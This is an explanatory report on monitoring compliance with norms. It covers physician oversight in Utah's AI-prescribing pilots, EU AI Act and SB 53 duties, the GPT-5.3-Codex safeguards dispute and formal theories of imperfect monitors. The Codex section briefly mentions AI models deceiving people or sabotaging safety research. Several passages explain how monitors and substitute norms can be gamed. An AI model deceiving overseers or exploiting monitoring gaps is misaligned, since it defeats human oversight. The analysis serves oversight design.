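*Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration* (2026) computes alignments for unfinished cases. In a drone mission, the same method could alert someone to a missing approval before take-off. But an algorithm derives the sepsis model from the hospital log by finding the usual pathway, so the model reflects a descriptive norm, not a prescriptive one.

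The best protection against false entries is a second record made by someone or something else. The drone's position log can confirm that a flight took place and when, and the forecast provider's server may show whether anyone opened the forecast that morning. When the only record of a step is a ticked box, conformance checking can establish that somebody ticked the box but not that anyone carried out the step.

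## Checking the procedures of organisations that build and use AI

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system chooses from a list of preapproved topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne. Utah waived some of its rules to allow the pilot, and in return the company agreed to have physicians check the prescriptions.

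The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow an attached safety protocol. The company is therefore the norm addressee, and the monitored subject is the procedure as its physicians and software carry it out.

### Writing the Utah rules as checks on a log

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on, but published accounts differ on the details. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's blog.

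| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News, from the company's blog |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | One physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI system prescribes, and a physician does reviews daily | The AI system prescribes, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a sample every week | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

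An early prescription with only one approval would follow the rules in one column and violate those in the other. A monitor would have to use the protocol in the contract, which the parties can amend only in writing with every party's signature.

Suppose the company's version is the right one. The log then needs the time of each prescription, the time and result of each review, and the reviewer's identity. A program could run these checks:

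1. In the first stage, two different physicians approved each prescription before the system issued it.
2. In the second stage, a physician reviewed each prescription within seven days.
3. In the third stage, physicians reviewed at least 10% of each month's prescriptions, and every case with an escalation or side effect.
4. Before each change of stage, physicians agreed with the system in at least 95% of cases, no patient had a serious adverse event, and the state gave written approval. The first stage lasted at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

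If $t(p)$ is the time when the system issued prescription $p$, and $a_i(p)$ is the time when physician $i$ approved it, the first check is

$$\exists\, i \neq j: \quad a_i(p) < t(p) \ \land\ a_j(p) < t(p)$$

This formula leaves out the word "independently". To check independence, the log would also have to show that neither physician saw the other's decision before making their own.

### Which checks would reveal a careless review

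None of the four checks would reveal that physicians were approving prescriptions without reading them. Careless approval would even help the company pass the fourth check, because reviewers who approve everything agree with the system 100% of the time. Poor oversight therefore makes it easier for the company to reach the figures that allow it to reduce oversight.

As with the approval of military targets, an access log would reveal only the worst reviews, such as when a physician gives approval without opening the patient's photographs.

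Comparing reviewers with one another is more informative. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state expects companies to report publicly every quarter how often reviewers disagree with the AI system, next to a measured rate of disagreement between humans. Let $h$ be the share of cases in which two physicians disagree with each other, and $m$ the average share in which a physician disagrees with the system. Whenever two physicians choose differently, at least one of them must differ from the system, so

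$$h \leq 2m$$

Suppose physicians who can't see the system's recommendations disagree with one another in 12% of cases. If they judged the same cases in the same way during the pilot, they would disagree with the system in at least 6% of them. If the log showed only 1%, seeing the recommendations would have changed their answers. The system also couldn't reach the 95% target without influencing its reviewers.

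A good recommendation can persuade a careful physician, so that influence isn't necessarily carelessness. The baseline and pilot rates also have to use the same definition of disagreement. A physician may approve a treatment as acceptable even though they would have chosen a different one, which the baseline would count as a disagreement but the pilot's log would not.

An auditor could also test the physicians with planted errors, such as photographs of severe acne alongside a prescription the system should never have issued. The patients would be fictitious, so any error the physicians missed would harm nobody.

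The monthly sample in the third stage can also miss bad prescriptions. If the system makes five in a month, a random 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). The extra reviews would catch bad prescriptions that lead to a recorded side effect, but an ineffective cream might not cause one. The sample has to be random, so the company should not choose which cases its physicians see.

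Utah had an earlier dispute about this kind of evidence. Doctronic, another company, began using AI to renew prescriptions there in January 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. Those physicians worked with Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, which is more reassuring than the 91% alone.

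In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot and the state refused. The dispute was about whether the agreed oversight was good enough, so a log showing that Doctronic had followed every rule would not have resolved it.

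### The EU's duties for high-risk AI

Utah negotiates terms with one company at a time, whereas the EU's AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Addressee | Main duty | What a monitor can observe |
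|---|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Provider | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | Whether the logs exist and which events they cover |
| 14: human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The controls, the interface and the instructions |
| 17: quality management | Provider | Keep written procedures for matters such as testing, data and staff responsibilities | The documents and records of the tests |
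| 26: use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Training records, staff rosters and stored logs |
| 72: post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | The monitoring plan, the data and any corrections |

Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance before sale, with no outside body involved. National market surveillance authorities can later demand documents and logs, and can demand source code under stricter conditions.

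The log could record that a recruiter accepted the system's ranking of job applicants 200 times in a row, but this would not establish a violation. Article 14 requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires the employer to choose competent overseers, but neither sets a minimum number of times that overseers must disagree with the system.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, is easier to check. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, and the log must identify both people. The rule resembles Utah's two-physician rule and is just as open to careless approval.

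Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, point out that earlier EU laws required human control without defining it. The AI Act goes into more detail but leaves technical matters to private standards bodies. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. These standards could give monitors more precise rules to check, but they would also move some important decisions about human oversight out of the legislature.

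### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The duties in Articles 12, 14, 17 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start for most stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates in Article 113. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

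The effect of the postponement on Article 72 is less straightforward, because the postponement concerns Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But post-market monitoring is meant to establish whether a high-risk system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, so a provider has little to monitor under Article 72 until those requirements apply.

Other parts of the Act are in force. Its original bans have applied since February 2025, and two more took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

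In December 2026, an employer that deletes its hiring system's logs after a month is not violating Article 26, although it may be breaking another law. An auditor can still report that the employer isn't ready for the article's log-keeping duty, as long as the report doesn't call this a violation.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, regulates the largest AI developers partly by holding them to rules they write themselves. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

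These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides before deployment whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors and makes sure staff follow the framework. The company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

A large developer also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

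Suppose a company commits in its framework to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, but releases a model and tests it a week later. The company has violated its framework even if the test finds no dangerous capabilities. If it then knowingly claims that it tested the model on time, it commits a second violation.

A monitor could detect the late test by comparing the test records with the release date, but outsiders normally see only the release date. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, but it doesn't require a regular outside audit.

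The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to test "at appropriate intervals" is harder to break than one to test every three months. The requirement to publish changes helps outsiders notice when a company weakens a specific promise, but it does not help if the promise was vague from the start.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability "High" under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

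OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with the law.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the relevant documents were ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, and that it should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

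Both sides agreed that OpenAI had given the model a High rating and released it. They disagreed mainly about what the framework required, so more detailed logs would not have resolved the dispute. The critics' point about timing is strong even if the wording was ambiguous, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed it before the release. If a company may decide after a release what its own rules mean, a monitor can't tell beforehand what would count as a violation.

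Developers sometimes report their own departures from their procedures. When Anthropic updated its safety framework in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Disclosures like this are useful because outsiders would have struggled to discover either lapse, but they don't show how many other departures from its framework a company missed or chose not to report. A company that reports none may have followed its framework perfectly or may not have checked.

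### OpenAI's procedures from research to release

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, meaning an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards.

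OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes procedures for three phases. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour. After public release, it adds further protections against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

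The review before staff use is important because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has access to it. For this step, a monitor could check whether:

- the safety case was complete before the reviewers made their decision
- the reviewers gave their approval before the first employee outside the research team used the model
- the model that staff received was the version the reviewers had assessed
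- the company met any conditions the reviewers had set

All of these could be true even if the reviewers barely read the safety case. Their written questions, the changes that followed, and examples of models they delayed would be better evidence of a real review. A committee that never delays a model may still be reviewing carefully, because the teams it works with may be well prepared.

Some of OpenAI's technical procedures are easier to check. The company says that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could issue test orders at random times and measure how long output continues after each one. This would show whether the mechanism works, but not whether managers would use it when they should.

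### Who should check a developer

One proposal for giving outsiders better evidence is to have an independent party review whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, expect this to improve compliance and give others more confidence in the company, but warn that the reviews could also create security risks, cost money and damage reputations. They suggest options ranging from a minimal review to a comprehensive one.

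A company could pass a compliance review and fail a model evaluation, or the reverse, because they assess different things. If the framework requires a test before release, a compliance reviewer checks whether staff ran it in time and acted on the result. A model evaluator checks whether the model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are to assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure environment at the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The pilot gives outsiders closer access than published documents do, but it mainly assesses the technology and its safeguards. It would become a compliance review if the assessors also compared the company's decisions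 with its framework.

The main options for checking a developer differ in what the monitor can see and what it stands to lose:

| Monitor | Access | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, through self-report | Potentially all records | None | To appear compliant, but also to avoid penalties for false statements |
| Internal audit | Broad, if managers cooperate | Limited, but greater if auditors report to the board | To find problems early without damaging their own careers |
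| Outside reviewer | Whatever the contract or law allows | Greater, but weaker if the company chooses and pays the reviewer | To protect a reputation for accuracy, but also to win more work |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows, often on request | Usually the greatest | To protect the public, but sometimes also to support the industry or its own programme |

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework, which meant that the model needed stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that the company does not always choose the most convenient rating. But its staff set the threshold, ran the assessment and decided what to publish, so one inconvenient rating can't show that its other self-assessments are reliable.

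Regulators have mixed incentives too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists protecting the public and fostering innovation among the office's objectives. The office relies on monthly data from the companies it supervises, and a failed pilot could reflect badly on the office for approving it. At Nolla, the chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot.

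An outside reviewer with full access, chosen by someone other than the company, would usually provide the strongest evidence about adherence. Utah's contract makes something like this possible by allowing Nolla to share data with state-vetted auditors. Individual records must be de-identified for outside validation, which protects patients but prevents an auditor from asking them whether their records are accurate.

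The state could still choose the auditor and let the auditor draw the 10% sample. Physicians with no ties to Nolla could then judge the sampled cases without seeing the AI system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If they often objected to prescriptions that Nolla's physicians had approved, the state would have reason to investigate those reviews, even if every approval in the log was on time.

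## What a monitor can establish from incomplete observation

In the Utah pilot's log, a careful approval and a careless one can look identical. If a monitor cannot distinguish a trace that complies with a norm from one that violates it, the monitor cannot determine whether either trace complies.

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) presents a formal theory of monitoring with incomplete observation. A designer can use it to work out in advance whether a particular monitor can check a particular norm.

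### Traces that look the same

In this theory, a norm is the set of traces that obey it. For each trace $r$ that might occur, a monitor $m$ produces a set $m(r)$, which contains every trace that fits the monitor's observations. Bulling and colleagues define four properties:

- An ideal monitor always identifies exactly what happened, so $m(r) = \{r\}$ for every trace.
- A correct monitor never rules out what really happened, so $r \in m(r)$ for every trace. A noisy camera that registers a car on an empty road is not correct.
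- A consistent monitor treats traces symmetrically. If two traces both fit what it observed, each is also in the set that it would produce for the other.
- A broken monitor produces an empty set for at least one trace, which means that nothing that could have happened fits its observations.

They leave the detection of faulty monitors to future research.

The monitor reports a violation if every trace in $m(r)$ breaks the norm, and adherence if every trace obeys it. If $m(r)$ contains traces of both kinds, the monitor is undecided. A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation. A monitor that is both sound and complete for a norm is sufficient for it.

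A correct monitor is sound. The real trace is in $m(r)$, so if every trace in the set breaks the norm, the real one does too. But a correct monitor may be undecided about real violations.

An ideal monitor is sufficient for every norm, but a monitor doesn't have to be ideal to be sufficient for a particular norm. For example, a sensor that detects every time a drone enters a restricted zone is enough to check a rule against entering it, even though the sensor can't show where else the drone went.

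### Approving a route without reading it

Suppose an officer must not approve a drone's route without reading it first. The table shows the verdicts of two monitors on four possible traces. The first monitor has only a record of approvals, and the second also has a record of when the officer opened the file.

| Trace | What the officer does | Obeys the norm? | Approvals only | Approvals and file openings |
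|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the file, reads the route and approves it | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | Opens the file and approves the route without reading it | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 | Approves the route without opening the file | No | Undecided | Violation |
| 4 | Does not approve the route | Yes | Adherence | Adherence |

If the monitor sees only approvals, the first three traces look the same, so it misses both violations. The second record separates trace 3 from the others, provided the officer can't read the route anywhere else, such as on a printout, but traces 1 and 2 still look the same.

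Bulling and colleagues express norms and monitors in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The formula $\bigcirc p$ means that $p$ is true at the next step, $\Box p$ that it is always true from now on, and $\Diamond p$ that it is true now or at some later step. The formula $p\,U\,q$ means that $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true. If $a$ stands for approving the route and $r$ for having read it, the norm is

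$$(\neg a\; U\; r) \lor \Box \neg a$$

In words, the officer either doesn't approve until after reading, or never approves. The second half is needed because $p\,U\,q$ requires $q$ to happen eventually, and an officer who never reads or approves the route has done nothing wrong.

The simplest monitors test a single formula, which divides all traces into two groups. One monitor uses the record of approvals to test $\Diamond a$. With the record of file openings, a second monitor can test whether the officer opened the file before any approval. Combining two monitors keeps only the traces that fit both sets of observations. When trace 1 occurs, the first monitor leaves traces 1, 2 and 3 possible, the second leaves 1, 2 and 4, and together they leave 1 and 2.

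Combining monitors can catch violations that a single monitor would miss. In one of the paper's examples, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must not be on the narrow stretch at the same time. Three monitors each detect one way of breaking these rules, and together they detect every violation.

A sufficient monitor always exists in theory, because a monitor could test the norm's own formula, but that would require observing whether the officer read the route. In practice, an organisation needs to know whether the monitor it has is sufficient. Bulling and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for both single and combined monitors, which makes it as hard as model checking in the same logic. A program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the system model and the formulas,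 but known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Four traces are easy to check by hand, but a whole mission with many people and steps may be difficult even for software.

### A weaker norm that the monitor can check

If a monitor isn't sufficient for a norm, the organisation can improve the monitor or check a different norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, show how to calculate the best substitute. The monitor must be able to check the substitute in every case, and anyone who obeys the original norm must also obey the substitute. Among the norms that meet both conditions, the best one misses the fewest violations of the original.

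They write a prohibition as $(c, P(\varphi), d)$, which means that once $c$ is true, $\varphi$ is forbidden until $d$ is true. The rule for the officer is

$$(received,\ P(approve),\ read)$$

To get the substitute, a program replaces any part of the prohibition that the monitor can't observe. It replaces $c$ and $\varphi$ with narrower conditions, which are true only when the original is, and $d$ with a broader condition, which is true whenever the original is. In each case it picks the closest such condition that the monitor can observe. All three changes make the prohibition harder to violate.

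Here the monitor can observe that the officer received the plan and approved it, so only "read" has to change. An officer who has read the route must have opened the file, which gives

$$(received,\ P(approve),\ opened)$$

The substitute norm forbids approving a route before opening the file. A monitor that checks this norm flags trace 3 but not trace 2. Suppose the officer made 100 approvals, and read the route in 80 cases, opened the file without reading the route in 15, and never opened the file in 5. The monitor would detect 5 of the 20 violations and produce no false positives.

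If only approvals are recorded, the closest observable replacement for "read" is a condition that is always true. The prohibition on approving a route before reading it would then lapse as soon as it began, and nobody could violate it. The same would happen if the designers didn't program in the assumption that reading requires opening the file. If they did, but some officers read printouts instead, the monitor would wrongly report people who had read the route as violators.

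The paper also gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit monitored by a camera that can only detect speeds above 70. The best substitute rule the camera can enforce is a limit of 70, so drivers going over 60 but no faster than 70 are not caught. On a long motorway, the authorities may have to choose between a few accurate cameras, which enforce the real limit in a few places, and many cheaper ones, which enforce a looser limit in more places.

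Finding the best substitute can take exponential time, but checking a trace against it takes only one pass and one stored bit, which records whether the norm is in force.

The calculation leaves out how people respond to the substitute. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms an organisation really monitors, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But if officers learn that the unit checks only whether they open the file, the ones responsible for the 5 obvious violations can open it without reading it. The monitor would then detect no violations, although there would be just as many.

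Avoiding false accusations is a sensible priority when a verdict leads to punishment. If a verdict leads only to a review, an organisation may prefer to catch every violation and accept some false alarms. With these two records, it would then have someone else review every route the officer approved.

### Working out what nobody observed

Sometimes the available observations leave only one explanation for what happened between them. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such use such cases to detect violations that no sensor recorded, without changing the norm or adding sensors. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids moving into an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

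At the start, robot 1 is in office A, robot 2 is in D and robot 3 is in E. All three then move, but the cameras record only robot 1 going from A to B. In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have gone from E to A in the first step, when robot 1 occupied A, so it violated the norm.

No camera records robot 2, but the corridors from D lead only to A and E, and each had a robot in it. Robot 2 therefore violated the norm whichever way it went. Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified" and robot 2's "discovered", because the monitor can establish that robot 2 violated the norm but not which move it made.

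The paper tests two ways of making these inferences. The full method searches through every combination of moves that fits the observations and keeps the moves that appear in all of them. This can take exponential time. A faster method considers each robot's possible moves separately. The table shows the share of violations the faster method detected in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots.

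| Corridors with cameras | Direct observation alone | Faster method: identified | Faster method: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

In small simulations of the same kind, the two methods performed about equally well. The full method did clearly better in more complex simulations with several norms. When the monitor had a 40% chance of observing each action, the full method detected 56% of violations in small groups, compared with 45% for the faster method and 32% for direct observation.

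These inferences depend on an accurate model of what is possible. In the example, every robot has to move at every step. If robot 2 could have stayed in D, the monitor could not conclude that the robot had violated a norm. The simulated robots chose their moves at random, so they never deliberately used the corridors without cameras, which people might do.

The method works well for the drone's route norms. Suppose a position log has a four-minute gap, and the drone was on opposite sides of a restricted zone before and after it. If the shortest way around the zone is 10 kilometres and the drone's top speed is 100 kilometres an hour, the detour would have taken at least six minutes, so the drone must have crossed the zone.

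It is less useful for monitoring the officer, because an officer can take every later step without having read the plan. The exception is when the approval comes too soon for anyone to have read it.

### Choosing what to observe

Sensors and records cost money, so an organisation may have to choose which to pay for. Criado gives the residents of the smart home two more norms, which forbid them to turn the thermostat up or down. A device that records every use of the air conditioner costs 5, a window sensor costs 1 and the budget is 5.

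Criado scores each set of sensors by its coverage of the norms. Coverage is the share of a norm's elements that the sensors can reveal, added up over all the norms. A norm's elements are the action it regulates and the conditions under which it starts and stops applying.

The air-conditioner device fully covers the two thermostat norms. It also reveals when the air conditioner goes on and off, which are two of the three elements of the window norm, so it scores $1 + 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{8}{3}$. The window sensor scores only $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Buying both would give a perfect score of 3 but cost 6. The monitor therefore chooses the air-conditioner device, which detects a resident who turns up the temperature but misses one who opens the window. With only the window sensor, it would miss both, because it couldn't tell whether the air conditioner was on.

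Finding the best set of sensors is NP-hard, so Criado approximates it with a program that builds two sets, adding one sensor at a time. For the first set, the program picks whichever sensor adds the most coverage, and for the second, whichever adds the most coverage for its cost. It then keeps the better set. This works reasonably well because a sensor adds less when the monitor already has others that reveal the same things. The method guarantees only about 32% of the best possible coverage.

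Criado's monitor did much better in simulations. In small ones, where a program could try every possible set of sensors, it detected 89% as many violations and fulfilments as the best set. It also detected 7% to 16% more than a monitor that spent its budget on the cheapest sensors. A third monitor predicted what agents would do next and chose new sensors at every step. It detected 1% to 4% more than Criado's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Criado's took 71% to 94% less time. On four standard planning problems with randomly generated norms, Criado's monitor detected more than the predictive one.

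Coverage can be misleading. The rule against launching a drone without approval has three elements: the launch, the lack of approval that puts the rule in force, and the approval that ends it. A position tracker would cover a third of the rule and the planning file two thirds, but neither can detect a violation without the other. Criado's separate classification of norms as perfectly, partially or not detectable is more useful here, because it classes the rule as not detectable with either source alone. An appendix to the paper explains how to account for differences in the importance of norms.

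Criado assumes that observations can be incomplete but never wrong. The proof that the monitor's verdicts are reliable depends on this assumption, so it would not apply to a log with false entries.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a software monitor that chooses which facts to observe, within a limit, and can change its choice over time. A drone unit could do something similar by concentrating on the planning file before take-off and the position log afterwards.

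### Paying participants to monitor one another

An organisation can also ask participants to do the monitoring. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) studies a website where users may not post things like defamatory comments or copyrighted images. Each post uses one token, and users can earn tokens by checking other people's posts before they appear.

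A user who checks a post earns tokens only if they find a violation. If a share $b$ of posts break the rules, the reward is $1/b$ tokens, so a check earns one token on average. For example, if one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is five tokens.

When violations are accidental, and there are enough users who care enough about future posts, there is an equilibrium in which they check every post and catch every violation. Nobody could gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently.

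When users benefit from breaking the rules, perfect enforcement can't last. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that users catch every violation. Breaking the rules then never pays, so nobody does it.
2. If nobody breaks the rules, checking never earns a reward.
3. Checking takes some effort, so users who volunteer to check will say that they found nothing without looking.
4. Since nobody is really checking, breaking the rules pays again.

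Random checks avoid this problem. If an acceptable post is worth 1 to its author and a forbidden one is worth $\kappa$ when it gets through, the system should check posts with probability $1 - 1/\kappa$. A forbidden post then has an expected value of $\tfrac{1}{\kappa} \times \kappa = 1$, the same as an acceptable one. If $\kappa$ is 2, the system checks half of all posts.

The system adjusts this probability to keep violations at a rate the designer chooses. At a target of 1%, the reward for finding a violation is 100 tokens. The designer can make violations as rare as desired but can't eliminate them, because the people who check posts earn tokens only by finding violations.

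Tolerating a few bad posts may be acceptable, but tolerating real violations to keep reviewers motivated would be hard to defend in medicine or military aviation. Planted errors seem better there, because reviewers would have something to find even if everyone else followed the rules. The paper doesn't analyse this option.

The model also assumes that a user who checks a bad post will notice the violation and can prove it with almost no effort. This is plausible for a copyrighted image, but nobody can easily prove that an officer didn't read a route. In the model, effort is the only reason not to monitor, but a crew member might also keep quiet to protect a friend, to avoid retaliation from a superior, or because they had broken the same rule.

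Alechina and colleagues consider collusion, where one user might deliberately post something forbidden so that a friend could find it and collect the reward. This isn't profitable if the system randomly chooses who checks each post and who pays the reward.

In simulations of the token system with about 1,000 users, the distribution of tokens stayed close to what the theory predicted and recovered from a very unequal start in about five rounds per user. This is evidence that the currency would be stable, but it doesn't show how carefully real people would check.

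### Grading how acceptable an output is

Some norms depend on so many uncertain circumstances that a score would be more informative than the three verdicts described so far. A group at Utrecht University has developed a monitor that gives such a score for AI systems. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) gives the example of a system that recommends treatments and has learned from the data of several hospitals. A hospital may have its own protocols, so a recommendation can be reasonable in general but unacceptable there. People have to decide what is acceptable, and the monitor only compares the system's output with their decision.

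*Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) represents acceptable behaviour with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables, such as symptoms and diagnoses, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Probability tables show how strong the dependencies are, and a program can use them to calculate the probability of any combination of values. The network includes the AI system's inputs and outputs, and facts about the context that the system may not take into account. It is meant to represent what should happen, so experts build it from their knowledge of protocols instead of training it on what usually happens.

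The monitor then measures how badly an output conflicts with the inputs. An existing measure of conflict, by Jensen and colleagues, would also react to an unusual combination of symptoms, which isn't the AI system's fault. Onnes and colleagues remove that part. For an output $o$, inputs $i_1$ to $i_n$ and a context $c$, their measure is

$$IOconfl(o, i \mid c) = \log \frac{Pr^N_c(o) \cdot Pr^N_c(i_1 \wedge \dots \wedge i_n)}{Pr^N_c(o \wedge i_1 \wedge \dots \wedge i_n)}$$

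$Pr^N_c$ is the probability according to the normative model, given the context. The measure is positive if the inputs make the output less likely in that context, and negative if they make it more likely.

Here is an example with invented probabilities. An AI system chooses one of four treatments for a patient. In this hospital, according to the normative model, the chosen treatment has a probability of 0.80, the patient's combination of symptoms has a probability of 0.10, and the two together have a probability of 0.06. With natural logarithms, the conflict is

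$$\log \frac{0.80 \times 0.10}{0.06} = \log 1.33 \approx 0.29$$

With the obvious threshold of zero, the monitor flags a recommendation when the treatment's probability falls, even if that probability remains high. This score is above zero, so the monitor would flag the recommendation, even though the treatment has a probability of $0.06 / 0.10 = 60\%$ for a patient with these symptoms and is still the most likely of the four.

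The monitor can also miss a poor recommendation. Suppose the normative model gives a second treatment a probability of 5% in general and 10% for this patient. The symptoms make that treatment more likely, so the conflict is negative and the monitor doesn't flag the recommendation, even though the other treatments have a combined probability of 90%.

Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, therefore propose a threshold that changes with the output and the context. If the system has $r$ possible outputs, the threshold is

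$$\tau = \log\big(r \cdot Pr^N_c(o)\big)$$

| | Common treatment | Rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in this context | 80% | 5% |
| Probability for this patient | 60% | 10% |
| Conflict | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| Verdict with a threshold of zero | Flag | No flag |
| Changing threshold $\tau$ | 1.16 | −1.61 |
| Verdict with the changing threshold | No flag | Flag |

The new rule can be simplified because $Pr^N_c(o)$ appears in both the measure and the threshold and cancels out. The monitor flags an output exactly when its probability, given the inputs and the context, is below $1/r$, which is 25% with four treatments. The conflict measure is therefore unnecessary for the verdict, although it may still be useful as a score.

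The rule is also lenient when there are many possible outputs. With twenty treatments, the cut-off is 5%, so a treatment with a probability of 6% would pass even if another had 80%.

Onnes and colleagues tested the thresholds on a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, which experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had helped to build. They simulated an AI system by removing most of the network's variables, including the baby's age and whether it had lacked oxygen at birth. The monitor used the full network. They compared verdicts in 240 cases, with 40 combinations of symptoms in each of six contexts.

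Jensen's measure flagged 28 cases, the new measure with a threshold of zero flagged 12, and the new measure with the changing threshold flagged 5. They had only one flagged case in common. For one set of symptoms, the new measure with the changing threshold flagged a diagnosis of Fallot, a heart defect, only in the youngest babies who had lacked oxygen at birth. Jensen's measure flagged the same diagnosis in all six contexts, and the new measure with a threshold of zero flagged it in none.

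The experiment shows that the choice of threshold matters, but it does not show which threshold is best, because nobody had established which diagnoses were really unacceptable. The network is also an odd choice for testing normative monitoring, because it represents which diseases are likely. Its flags therefore indicate a doubtful diagnosis rather than a departure from a hospital's protocol.

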